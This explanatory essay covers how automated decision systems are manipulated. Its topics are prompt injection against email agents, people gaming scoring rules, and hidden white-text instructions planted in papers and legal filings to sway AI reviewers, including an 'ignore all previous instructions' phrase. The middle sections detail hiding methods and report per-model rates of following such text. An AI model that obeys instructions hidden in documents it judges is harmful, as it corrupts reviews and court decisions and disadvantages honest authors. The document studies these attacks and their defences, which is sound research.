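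Even if planted instructions worked in only 0.1% of attempts, about 100 out of 100,000 emails would succeed. An attacker can also test emails on an account with the same agent and send only one that works. Developers can make this harder by watching for repeated failures, as David C recommends.

### Can anyone eliminate the problem?

David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. Even OpenAI, which sells agents, said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, The Decoder reports.

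Their pessimism is about guarantees. With the database fix, a programmer can know that no visitor's text will run as a command, without testing every possible text. Training and filters offer no such guarantee for a language model, though the results for Fable 5.1 suggest that they can make it rare for an attack to succeed, at least if the attack is known. Rare failures may be acceptable in an assistant that drafts replies for someone to check, but they are harder to accept in one that can move money, because an attacker will keep trying to cause one.

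SQL injection took a long time to control even though a complete fix existed. According to David C, people first described it in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected them. Safe methods became the default only after a decade of breaches. He fears a similar wave of attacks as companies build language models into most of their software.

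The NCSC article therefore advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a risk that will remain, and to distrust any product whose seller promises to stop it. It suggests that designers work out the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can use, and limit those tools with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job.

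## What happens when the people being scored learn the scoring rule?

Someone who plants an instruction in an email is attacking a machine that somebody else uses. When a machine scores people, the people being scored also have reasons to influence the result. Phone-based lenders in Kenya, for instance, set loan sizes partly based on how applicants use their phones. An applicant who learns that frequent callers get bigger loans can make more calls.

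This is *strategic gaming*: changing the information a decision rule uses about oneself to get a better decision, without changing what the rule is supposed to measure. It differs from sabotage because a person who tapes a stop sign wants the car to make a mistake, whereas the applicant wants a loan and may not care whether granting it is a mistake. If she would have repaid anyway, her extra calls may lead the lender to the right decision.

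Gaming also differs from real improvement. Students who study for an exam raise their marks by learning the subject, which is what the exam is for. Sometimes the two are hard to tell apart. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which people said that getting larger loans was one of their main reasons for saving money in digital accounts. Those savings make people safer to lend to, even if they saved only to raise their scores, unless they withdraw the money soon after getting the loan.

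The break-even formula depended heavily on q, the share of decisions that someone attacks. Few people have a reason to tape a stop sign, but nearly everyone who applies for a loan or a benefit would like a better score, so q could be close to 1 if people know the rule and can game it easily. Björkegren and colleagues report that after local officials in Colombia learned the rule for awarding benefits, manipulation reached an amount equal to 7% of the national health and social security budget. When a census in Indonesia added a question about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning them by 16% in a later survey to look poorer. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

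### A game in which the rule-maker moves first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game between two players, the Jury and the Contestant. The Jury designs a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant, who knows the rule, then changes their own features if a better decision is worth the money or effort. The Jury wants decisions that are right for the Contestant's original features.

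Suppose a lender wants to accept people who naturally make at least 30 calls a week, and everyone is willing to make up to ten extra calls to get a loan. If the lender sets the threshold at 30, everyone who naturally makes 20 or more calls will get in. If it sets the threshold at 40, people who naturally make 30 will add ten calls and pass, while those who make 29 will give up. The lender's decisions are now correct, but everyone who naturally makes between 30 and 39 calls has to make pointless extra ones to get a loan the lender already wanted to give them.

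This works because the lender anticipates the response before publishing its rule. Ordinary machine learning models are built as if people will keep behaving as they did in the training data. The calculation was easy here because the lender looked at one behaviour and everyone faced the same cost, but in general it is very hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even finding a locally optimal rule, one that no small adjustment would improve, is as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Researchers who want to use the idea in practice therefore restrict the rules and costs to simple forms.

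### How much a person gains

The simplest useful form is a linear score, which multiplies each behaviour by a weight and adds up the results. In their later paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) combine such a score with the assumption that each further change in behaviour takes more effort than the last. For example, making a few extra phone calls is easy, but making a hundred takes the whole evening.

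Take a single behaviour with weight β, and suppose that changing it by an amount d costs the person ½cd², measured in points of score. The person gains βd points and chooses d to maximise

βd − ½cd².

This is highest when β − cd = 0, so the person changes the behaviour by β/c and the score rises by β²/c. With several behaviours, β becomes a list of weights and the costs form a table C, which also records whether changing one behaviour makes it easier to change another. Someone whose natural behaviour is x will then display

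x + C⁻¹β.

If the weight is 2 and the cost is 1, the person changes the behaviour by 2 units and gains 4 points, for effort worth 2 points. If the cost is 10, the person changes it by only 0.2 units and gains 0.4 points. Doubling the weight quadruples the gain, so a rule that relies heavily on one behaviour that is easy to change is likely to be gamed.

Whether gaming harms the decisions depends on how much these costs vary between people. Here are three invented applicants facing a weight of 2:

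| Applicant | Score without gaming | Score if everyone's cost is 1 | Score if A's cost is 10 and the others' is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 16 | 12.4 |
| B | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| C | 9 | 13 | 13 |

If gaming is equally hard for everyone, each applicant gains 4 points and the order stays the same. The lender can subtract 4 from each score and lose no accuracy. The applicants have still wasted their effort, and none of them can stop gaming alone without falling 4 points behind. If gaming is harder for some applicants than for others, A drops from first place to last. The lender can't undo this by subtracting the same number from every score, and if it doesn't know who finds gaming easy, it can't tell a naturally high score from one raised by gaming.

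Differences in how easily people can game a scoring rule can occasionally make it more accurate. If good programmers find it easier to game a test for programming jobs, their gaming is evidence of the skill the employer wants. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case like this, in which even a standard rule became more accurate when people gamed it. An employer would have to know that better programmers are better at gaming the test before relying on this effect.

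### The experiment in Nairobi

To find out what real people do, Björkegren and his co-authors recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that tracked more than 1,000 features of their phone use, including the number of calls and texts, the apps they opened and the battery level. The researchers modelled the app on Kenya's digital lenders, to which about 27% of adults owed money at the time. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid cash rewards instead, eventually up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) a week.

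In the first stage, the app offered random rewards for single behaviours, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. The researchers estimated the cost c of changing each behaviour by comparing these weeks with weeks without such rewards. The last column below follows from the β/c formula.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost | Extra actions a week if each earns one US cent |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
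| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Call made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different person who texts the user | 6.04 | 0.2 |

People can easily send texts, and their friends presumably text back, but they found it far harder to change their average call length. Average battery level, one of the features that best predicted people's characteristics, was also easy to fake, since anyone can leave a phone plugged in. The person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to game the rule as the person at the 10th, so gaming could have scrambled the ranking.

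In the second stage, the app paid people according to its guess about a characteristic, such as whether they had a high income or scored well on an intelligence test. Some participants faced a standard rule, which assumed that nobody would change their behaviour. Others faced a gaming-aware rule, which used the estimated costs of changing behaviour. The app told some people only which characteristic it was guessing. It showed others the exact weights and gave them a calculator for working out their earnings. Each rule used at most three behaviours so that people could read it on a small screen.

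The standard income rule, for example, paid 0.625 cents for each call and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. According to the formula, a typical participant who saw those weights should send about 11 fewer texts and gain around 4.5 cents. Participants who saw them sent roughly 17 fewer texts than usual, though this estimate has a wide margin of error. The gaming-aware rule cut the deduction to about a quarter and left the reward for calls almost unchanged, since calls are harder to fake.

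The researchers measured the typical gap between what the app paid someone and what it should have paid, given that person's true characteristics:

| Rule | Typical error, rule hidden | Typical error, rule revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Gaming-aware | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Revealing the standard rule made it perform 23% worse (plausible range 11% to 35%). The gaming-aware rule, when revealed, performed only 9.3% worse than the hidden standard rule (plausible range 1% to 18%) and about 11% worse than it did when hidden. For income alone, the difference between the two revealed rules could easily be due to chance.

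The 23% figure may not be typical. Björkegren and colleagues say that they deliberately chose characteristics for which the two rules differed enough to compare, and that these may be unusually sensitive to gaming. They also ran a check that left out people they had earlier paid to change the same behaviours. In this check, the standard rule's error was $5.12 when hidden and $4.68 when revealed, so disclosure appeared to help. The hidden figure is very noisy, and I wouldn't conclude that disclosure helps, but how much it raises error clearly depends on who is in the sample. The gaming-aware rule still did better than the standard one when both were public, with an error of $4.11 against $4.68.

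The rules were also weak predictors even without gaming, since phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income. A bank would want a much better predictor before lending money. The gaming-aware rule did about 2% worse than the standard one on data from weeks when nobody had a reason to game the scoring.

### Secrecy and retraining

A company that doesn't want to measure how hard its rule is to game can keep the rule secret, and this worked fairly well in Nairobi. Participants who knew only what the app was predicting were often wrong about how it did so. About 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction that lowered their reward, whereas about 75% of the changes among people who saw the weights went in the direction that raised it.

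Those participants had a week and little to gain. Outside an experiment, people can learn from each other's results. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models this by letting the Contestant estimate a hidden rule from examples. Björkegren and his co-authors recount a 2015 Bloomberg report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months. He worked out the rule, took $30,000 in one day and vanished. The lender would have had little warning from its record of past defaults.

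Secrecy also conflicts with people's wish to know how a machine judges them. European data protection law requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions. Companies and governments often reply that disclosure would let people cheat. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that this is true much less often than those organisations suggest. They ask how closely the features in a rule are tied to what it should measure, how easily people can change those features, and whether the changes lead to wrong decisions. A lender that mainly considers whether someone repaid earlier loans can probably disclose this with little risk, because people usually improve that record by repaying loans. The risk is greater for a lender that counts text messages, because applicants can change that number without becoming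 more likely to repay.

The Nairobi results fit this view reasonably well. Disclosure did the most damage to rules that relied on behaviours requiring little effort, and changing the weights removed more than half of the damage. Publishing a rule may sometimes even make scores fairer. If a secret rule leaks to a few well-connected applicants, gaming becomes easier for them but stays hard for everyone else, the arrangement that put applicant A in last place. Publication would give everyone the same information, though not the same skill or spare time.

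The other common defence is to retrain the rule regularly on recent data. In one of their simulations, Björkegren and colleagues built a standard rule from three behaviours and made gaming ten times as easy for half the population as for the rest. The squared error was 0.25 on the original data and about 4,200 once people responded to the rule. Retraining moved almost all the weight away from the behaviour people had been gaming, but people then gamed another one, and the error was still about 1,500. The next round of retraining brought back the original rule, and the two kinds of rule were still alternating after 1,000 rounds.

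A gaming-aware rule had a squared error of 7.3 on the original data and 6.9 in use. Anyone choosing by average error on ordinary behaviour would have rejected it, because the standard rule looked 29 times as accurate. The researchers picked the numbers in this simulation to show a large effect. When they used the costs they had measured in Nairobi, retraining nearly matched the gaming-aware rule after about four rounds, then got worse. For intelligence, it ended up worse than no retraining.

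An experiment with 1,557 people is an expensive way to measure how hard each behaviour is to fake. As a cheaper alternative, the researchers asked 171 people, mostly online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to each reward. The predictions were only loosely related to the experiment's measurements (a correlation of 0.30). In simulations, rules built from the predictions still did much better than the standard rule for income, and about as well for intelligence. A rough idea of which behaviours are easy to fake may therefore be enough to avoid the worst rules.

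### When is gaming wrong?

Some gaming corrects a bad scoring rule, though lenders tend to regard all of it as cheating. In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) examine gaming and countermeasures in credit scoring, hiring, criminal investigation and corporate reputation management. They consider the effects on accuracy, fairness in who gains and loses, efficiency and personal autonomy, and find that the law encourages some forms of gaming and countermeasures and discourages others, with mixed results.

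Those values can conflict even in a simple case. Imagine a reliable borrower who sends hundreds of texts a week for work, under a rule that treats texting as a sign of low income. If she moves the work texts to a second phone, she is gaming the rule, since her income hasn't changed. But the lender now has a more accurate picture of her, and the fraudster with 30 SIM cards did the opposite. Her trick is less fair to a neighbour who also texts for work and can't afford a second phone. It is also a waste of a phone, and the lender could have avoided the whole problem with a better rule. (Hiding instructions in a document for a language model to read is harder to defend on these grounds, while flattering a human interviewer is an old and mostly tolerated form of gaming.)

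Bambauer and Zarsky note that some people change their behaviour to protest against a system rather than to get a better result from it. Others want to avoid assessment altogether. In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen covered a Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a Flock camera. Flock's cameras read number plates and also identify vehicles by features such as make, colour and damage. The camera saw the Yaris but didn't classify it as a car, according to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*. Swearingen had run about 31 million tests beforehand.

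Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) gives a less flattering account of tests with the video channel Donut Media. Without the wrap, the camera detected a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen says it saves a picture only when its confidence is at least 75%. It still detected the Yaris with the bodywork covered, and failed to trigger only after the team covered the windows too. The driver then couldn't see out of them, and any police officer could easily have spotted the car.

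## Can authors, applicants and litigants sway a language model that judges their documents?

When a language model judges a document, the author can include a request to the model and hide it from human readers. Someone who games a credit score, by contrast, has to change their behaviour, or at least appear to.

In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post work before peer review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2026) identified 18 such papers by searching for typical phrases. The instructions were in white or microscopic type, which people overlook but software extracts with the rest of the text. In ten papers, the hidden text was just a request for a positive review. In three, it was an outline for the whole review, with groundbreaking strengths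 and trivial weaknesses. The same searches found nothing on four other preprint sites. The true number is probably higher, because authors can hide text in the copy they submit for review and delete it before they post the paper.

Litigants have tried it too. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) describes a Connecticut man who was suing the New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer. In a filing from late July 2026, he hid instructions in three-point white type telling any AI system to agree with him. Someone at the court noticed odd white space on the page. The court doesn't use AI to process documents, so no AI system there processed the instructions.

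There is much less evidence on job applications. Lin mentions that applicants have hidden white text in résumés to deceive screening software, but gives no figures for how many did so or how often it helped them.

### Why the experiments disagree

Most experiments use papers from machine-learning conferences, because some publish their reviews, including those of rejected papers. At ICLR, one of the largest, reviewers rate each paper from 1 to 10, where 6 means "borderline accept" and 8 means "accept".

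Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. Each model reviewed every paper once as submitted, once with a short added text calling it really good, and once with a short added text calling it really bad. The table shows how often six of the models gave a rating of 6 or more. Human reviewers of the same papers gave ratings that high 43% of the time.

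| Model | No added text | Added praise | Added criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 14% | 17% |

Praise raised GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate to 100%, changing its verdict on nearly half the papers. Mistral Medium also reached 100%, but it started at 99% and had almost no room to rise. Criticism lowered its rate to 0%, which shows that it was easy to steer. According to the study's summary, many models accept more than 95% of papers without any manipulation, but in the detailed results two of the ten do, and two more accept 94%.

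Llama, Qwen and a third model barely reacted. More than half the time, they also gave ratings that don't exist on ICLR's form, such as 4. Keuper speculates that models that follow instructions precisely are easier to manipulate, much as GPT-4o's better reading seemed to make it more vulnerable to printed signs.

*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also tested GPT-5-mini, on 1,441 papers, and found a far smaller effect. A hidden order to write a positive review raised the model's average rating from 6.86 to 7.21. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, tested 12 models on 898 papers, but looked only at papers that a model had rated below 8 without hidden text. GPT-5-mini raised its rating for 10% to 20% of these papers, depending on the conference, and gave 7% to 8% of them a new rating of 8 or more.

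So one model looks completely controllable in one experiment and fairly resistant in two others. Some of the difference comes from the measures used. An average rise of only 0.35 could mean that one paper in six gained two points. And a paper that moves from 5 to 6 counts as a success for Keuper but not under Li and colleagues' threshold of 8. But the measures can't explain all of the difference, because for acceptances to go from 54% to 100%, at least 46% of the ratings had to rise, which is more than twice the share in the later study.

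Differences in set-up can probably explain the different results. Keuper put the praise at the very start of the message, before the paper, where a model could easily treat it as the reviewer's own opinion. The other two teams put theirs inside the paper's file and began it with an order to ignore all previous instructions. Developers have very likely trained models to resist that phrase because it is so notorious. Zhu and colleagues also told the model to be critical and gave it a sample paper for each rating.

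The wording of the instruction matters a great deal. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the general order with a demand for a score of 10, GPT-5-mini, which had never given a 10 before, did so in 30% of cases. The older GPT-4o-mini did so in about 57%. Repeating an instruction several times made little difference in either study.

### Did the hidden text of 2025 work?

Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, tested five of the instructions found in real preprints. They put these instructions into two rejected papers, asked GPT-4o for reviews, and found no measurable effect on the ratings. They then wrote stronger instructions and tried them on 26 rejected papers. The most effective instruction raised GPT-4o's average rating from 7.93 to 9.79. The largest increase on Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested with two papers, was from 7.23 to 8.19.

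Collu and colleagues conclude that the instructions in the preprints didn't meaningfully affect peer review, but their test doesn't support such a broad conclusion. GPT-4o already rated both papers at about 8 without hidden text, which left little room for improvement, and reviewers use other models too. Li and colleagues hid an instruction with the same wording as the most common one in Lin's collection. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was available in mid-2025, the instruction raised the ratings of between 65% and 71% of the low-rated papers to 8 or more.

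But the text also has to reach the model. Keuper found that ChatGPT's website read white and microscopic text in an uploaded file, while Gemini's website missed both, apparently because it worked from an image of the page. Li and colleagues used a doctored font that shows people a harmless phrase while software extracts the instruction. The instructions hidden in preprints in 2025 may therefore have had little effect through either model, since GPT-4o read the text but was largely unaffected by it, and Gemini might have followed it but probably never received it.

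Some newer models resist this instruction well. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, raised between 0.3% and 4.9% of its low-rated papers to a score of 8 or more, and Claude Haiku 4.5 raised at most 7.6%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from May 2026, still raised 63% to 71%. The main test used one widely known instruction, so the low rates may not hold against more effective instructions.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested four complete reviewing systems, all running on models from 2025 or earlier. Most of the systems pass a paper through several steps or several simulated reviewers. The team hid text in 50 rejected papers and measured its effect on the system's own rating and on the rating that another model inferred from the written review.

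| System | Change in its own rating | Change in the inferred rating |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Layered Review (the team's own) | +0.26 | +0.70 |
| AgentReview | +0.43 | +1.68 |
| AI Reviewer | +1.32 | +0.72 |
| LLM-Review | gives no rating | +2.42 |

AgentReview appears more resistant to manipulation than AI Reviewer in one column and less resistant in the other. Its ratings hardly vary from paper to paper, so they are a poor measure of manipulation. The small averages for Multi-Layered Review are also misleading, because individual ratings moved a long way in both directions. The system detected the hidden text in eight of the 50 papers and usually treated it as a severe ethical violation. An author who hid text from that system would have a good chance of a better review and roughly a one-in-six chance of an accusation.

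### When a higher score changes a decision

Suppose a paper needs a score of t, would get x without hidden text, and gains d from it. The hidden text changes the decision only if

x < t ≤ x + d.

The first condition often fails because the models are lenient. Zhu and colleagues derived a passing score from human ratings of accepted papers, and GPT-5-mini gave at least that score to 479 of 500 papers that ICLR had rejected in 2023. Those 479 papers would not have needed manipulation to pass. Similarly, the large rise from 7.93 to 9.79 in the experiment by Collu and colleagues only changes an "accept" to a "strong accept".

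The second condition is hard to meet when people are involved. If one of a paper's four reviewers pastes it into a model, any gain in that review's score raises the average by only a quarter as much. The largest effect on GPT-4o, 1.86 points, becomes 0.47, and the 0.35 points on GPT-5-mini become 0.09. Only papers just below the acceptance threshold would benefit, and the person who makes the final decision can read the other reviews. A reviewer also has to use a model for the attempt to work. If one reviewer in ten did, about a third of papers with four reviewers would get at least one such review.

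An author may gain more from the model's usual tendency to rate papers highly than from any hidden text. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's ratings averaged 1.16 points above those of human reviewers, over three times the effect of the hidden instruction. The reviewer's own prompt also matters more than hidden text. With sample papers to compare against, the model gave half of the ICLR papers an 8. When the researchers asked it to act as the most critical member of a committee, it gave an 8 to only 7%, and the average rating fell by about a point. In an informal test, Lin found that hidden text had no effect when the reviewer explicitly asked for critical comments.

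All of this assumes a fixed pass mark. An employer who interviews the ten best of 200 applicants has none, and in that case a lenient model makes hidden text more useful. If the model gives half the applicants an 8, an applicant who gets a 10 by hiding an instruction moves to the top and takes an interview from an honest applicant. With a pass mark of 6, the extra two points would make no difference. Employers who let software rank applicants therefore have more reason to worry about hidden text than conferences where several people read each paper, although none of these studies tested résumés.

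### Rules and sanctions

Li and colleagues report that the organisers of ICLR 2026 class hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct. Lin prefers the milder label "questionable research practice", partly because intent is hard to prove. The hidden instructions in many of the preprints are worded almost identically, which suggests that authors copied them from one another, perhaps without much thought.

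One author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects this, arguing that a real trap would contain a neutral instruction, such as to review a different paper, and wouldn't benefit the author. The man in Connecticut similarly told Koebler that he had been carrying out an "audit" of the court's systems. But his instructions were to agree with his own filing, so they also fail Lin's test.

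Judge Walter Spader Jr. took away the man's right to file documents electronically, according to SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026). This is believed to be the first such sanction in the United States. The attempt could not have worked on the court, but that didn't matter to the judge. In the decision, which Koebler quotes at length, Spader reasons that a filing is addressed to both the court and the opposing party, and that a secret message in it deprives the opponent of the chance to answer. He compares it to having an automated agent secretly contact a juror.

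Jetstream Security's *A Court Just Fined Lawyers for Prompt Injection* (2026) describes two lawyers in Brazil who hid white text in a filing to a labour court, asking the court's AI to go easy on their case. The AI flagged the text, and the lawyers had to pay $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*.

Authors, applicants and litigants put their names on their documents, and the hidden text stays in the file as evidence, so penalties can deter them better than they deter someone who tapes a road sign at night. A fine of $16,000 can make an attempt not worth the risk, provided that somebody checks the file.

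Publishers disagree about whether reviewers may use AI. Among the 100 leading medical journals, 46% prohibit it, 32% allow limited use and 22% give no guidance, according to figures Lin cites. The AAAI, which runs another large AI conference, gave every paper submitted to its 2026 meeting an official AI review alongside the human ones. Authors who submit there know that a model will read their paper, but the AI review doesn't include a score they could try to inflate.

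### Traps for reviewers

Conference organisers have also hidden instructions in papers to catch reviewers who break the rules. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of ICML, a machine-learning conference, did this after some reviewers had explicitly agreed not to use language models. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction to include both in the review. The chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review containing both was strong evidence that somebody had given the file to a model. A person then checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer was only reporting the hidden text.

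The organisers caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews. They deleted those reviews. ICML requires authors to supply reviewers, and the organisers also rejected 497 papers whose authors had designated these people to meet that requirement. The true number of violations must be higher, because the trap was public knowledge for almost the whole review period and anyone who rewrote the model's output could escape it.

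NeurIPS, another large conference, set similar traps in 2026, and they caused some confusion. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, rejected a paper he was reviewing because he found hidden text in it and thought the authors were cheating. He reversed the rejection after finding hidden text in a second paper. Auer also objects that the traps treat reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, says researchers there were overwhelmingly in favour because they were tired of reviews copied from a chatbot.

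The traps and the cheating both rely on models following hidden instructions. In tests shortly before ICML's submission deadline, most models followed the organisers' hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. If developers teach models to ignore hidden text, it will be harder for authors to win praise with it and for conferences to catch reviewers who paste papers into a model.

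## Do people have comparable weaknesses?

A hidden request for a good review works only on a machine, because a human reviewer either misses it or takes offence. But people also have weaknesses, which swindlers have always exploited. The case for a stricter standard rests on the assumption that an opponent can't make people fail as easily, as repeatedly or as widely as machines. Researchers have tested this most directly with pictures, using the same methods that fool image classifiers.

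### Altered pictures

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs so that ten neural networks would mistake a cat for a dog, a spider for a snake, or broccoli for cabbage, or the reverse. They blurred the networks' input roughly as the eye does, to make the changes more likely to work on people. They changed colour values by up to 32 steps on a scale of 255, which is visible on a screen but leaves the animal or vegetable easy to recognise. 38 people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random pattern, and pressed one of two buttons.

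At that speed, people also make mistakes with unaltered photographs, so as a control the researchers turned the alteration upside down before adding it to the picture. This creates just as much clutter but hardly affects a network. People made more mistakes when the alteration was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) analyses what appear to be the same data and puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. The alterations fooled two networks between 57% and 89% of the time, though neither network had been used to design them.

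With no time limit, people generally name the right animal, but the effect may not vanish completely. In an untimed online version, participants confused cats and dogs 13.5% of the time, versus 8.9% for the upside-down control. Veerabadran and colleagues suspect that some of the alterations simply cover up useful details.

Their main experiments used much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 steps. Participants looked at two versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked and picked the one that looked more like a cat, for example. Sometimes the photograph showed something else, such as an omelette, and they still had to pick the more cat-like version. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments, and their choices matched the networks' roughly 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance. Even a two-step change had a measurable effect, with people making the choice the attacker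 wanted in 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that the attackers hadn't used to design the changes did so in 85.3%.

Tiny alterations influence people, but only enough to tip a choice between two nearly identical pictures. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked what a picture showed, which is the simpler kind of question a driver approaching a junction has to answer, participants made few mistakes, even with the largest changes.

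*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports a far larger effect, achieved by designing the changes on networks trained to resist adversarial examples. The 119 participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from nine kinds of animal. About 90% of their answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, while guessing would give 11%. Changes of the same size designed on an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste doesn't seem to explain the result.

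These changes were small only when measured as a distance between pictures, with every colour value treated as a coordinate. Gaziv and colleagues allowed a distance of 30 between the original and the altered version, while two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart. A change of that size, spread evenly, would shift each colour value by about 8% of its range, or 20 steps out of 255. People needed about twice as much change as a comparable robust network before they made as many errors.

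It is also unclear whether the participants were wrong. If a network adds enough of a cat to a photograph of a dog, "cat" may be a reasonable answer. Elsayed and colleagues dealt with this by relying on what people see when they have plenty of time, but the longest viewing time Gaziv and colleagues report is under a second.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in an attack on a machine. Pictures that fooled an unusually robust network fairly often changed what people saw too. Both the network and human observers took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain. The finding is preliminary, and the pictures were very small, so a slight change can remove much of what identifies an object. But together with Gaziv's results, it suggests that a network's mistakes become more like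 people's as the network becomes harder to fool.

Researchers disagree about how much people and networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can reliably guess which wrong label a machine will give a picture. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that this agreement fell almost to chance once researchers controlled for the choice of pictures and possible answers. This dispute is about guessing a machine's answer, which a person can do without being fooled.

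All the attacks on human vision were transfer attacks, since nobody can compute a gradient through a brain. Gaziv and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower bounds. Better models of human vision might produce stronger attacks.

### Steered choices

Someone can also exploit people through their decisions rather than their eyesight. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a program to do this. They trained a network on records of 484 players to predict people's next move in a simple game. They then trained a second program to steer this simulated player and tested it on 157 real people.

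In each round of the game, a player picks the left or the right square and sees a smiling face for a win or a sad one for a loss. The program decided beforehand which squares would win, but it had to give each square exactly 25 wins over the whole game. Even so, people picked the square the program was steering them toward 70% of the time. The program put wins on that square when the player was likely to choose it, and put wins on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one, so players seldom saw the other square's wins.

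The second experiment tested self-control. People had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The program raised the average number of mistakes in 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7 by reordering the shapes, without data on how any individual was responding.

In the third experiment, people could invest money with a partner, who received three times the amount and decided how much to return. A program playing the partner repaid generously at first to win the investor's trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It learned this strategy, which is much like a con artist's, from data, and it earned more than a partner that repaid at random.

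Dezfouli called the implications "potentially quite staggering" in a news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where he worked. The results are more modest. Participants earned 40 cents plus about a cent for each win or unit of money, so they had little reason to be careful, and the program controlled everything that happened to them in the game. Even so, they chose the other square in almost a third of rounds.

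### Phishing

Phishing is the closest human equivalent of prompt injection. An attacker sends a message worded to make the reader click a link, type in a password or pay a false invoice. Many employers send harmless imitations to their own staff, which gives researchers something close to an attack success rate for people.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) studied more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, who received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. The employer randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training, which appeared when they clicked, or to a control group that saw only an error page. The email's wording mattered most. One about an Outlook password fooled about 2% of people, while one about holiday policy fooled about 31%. More than 56% of staff clicked at least once. The training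 lowered the failure rate by 1.7 percentage points on average, perhaps because over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds.

An attacker trying to get into an organisation may need only one person to click a link in an email. An email that fools 1% of readers would get nearly 200 clicks from a staff of just under 20,000.

Other trials also found little benefit from training. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) compared lectures, interactive exercises and no training among 12,511 employees of a US financial technology company, and found no significant difference in how often people clicked on phishing emails. The difficulty of the email did matter, with 7% clicking on the easiest to spot and 15% on the hardest.

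Training can even backfire. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) followed 19,341 university employees through 17 imitation phishing campaigns. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people, but the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the lesson itself raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Lessons that appealed to emotion or simple rules of thumb, or that urged people to report suspicious emails, largely removed this effect. Showing people an annotated copy of the email slightly increased it.

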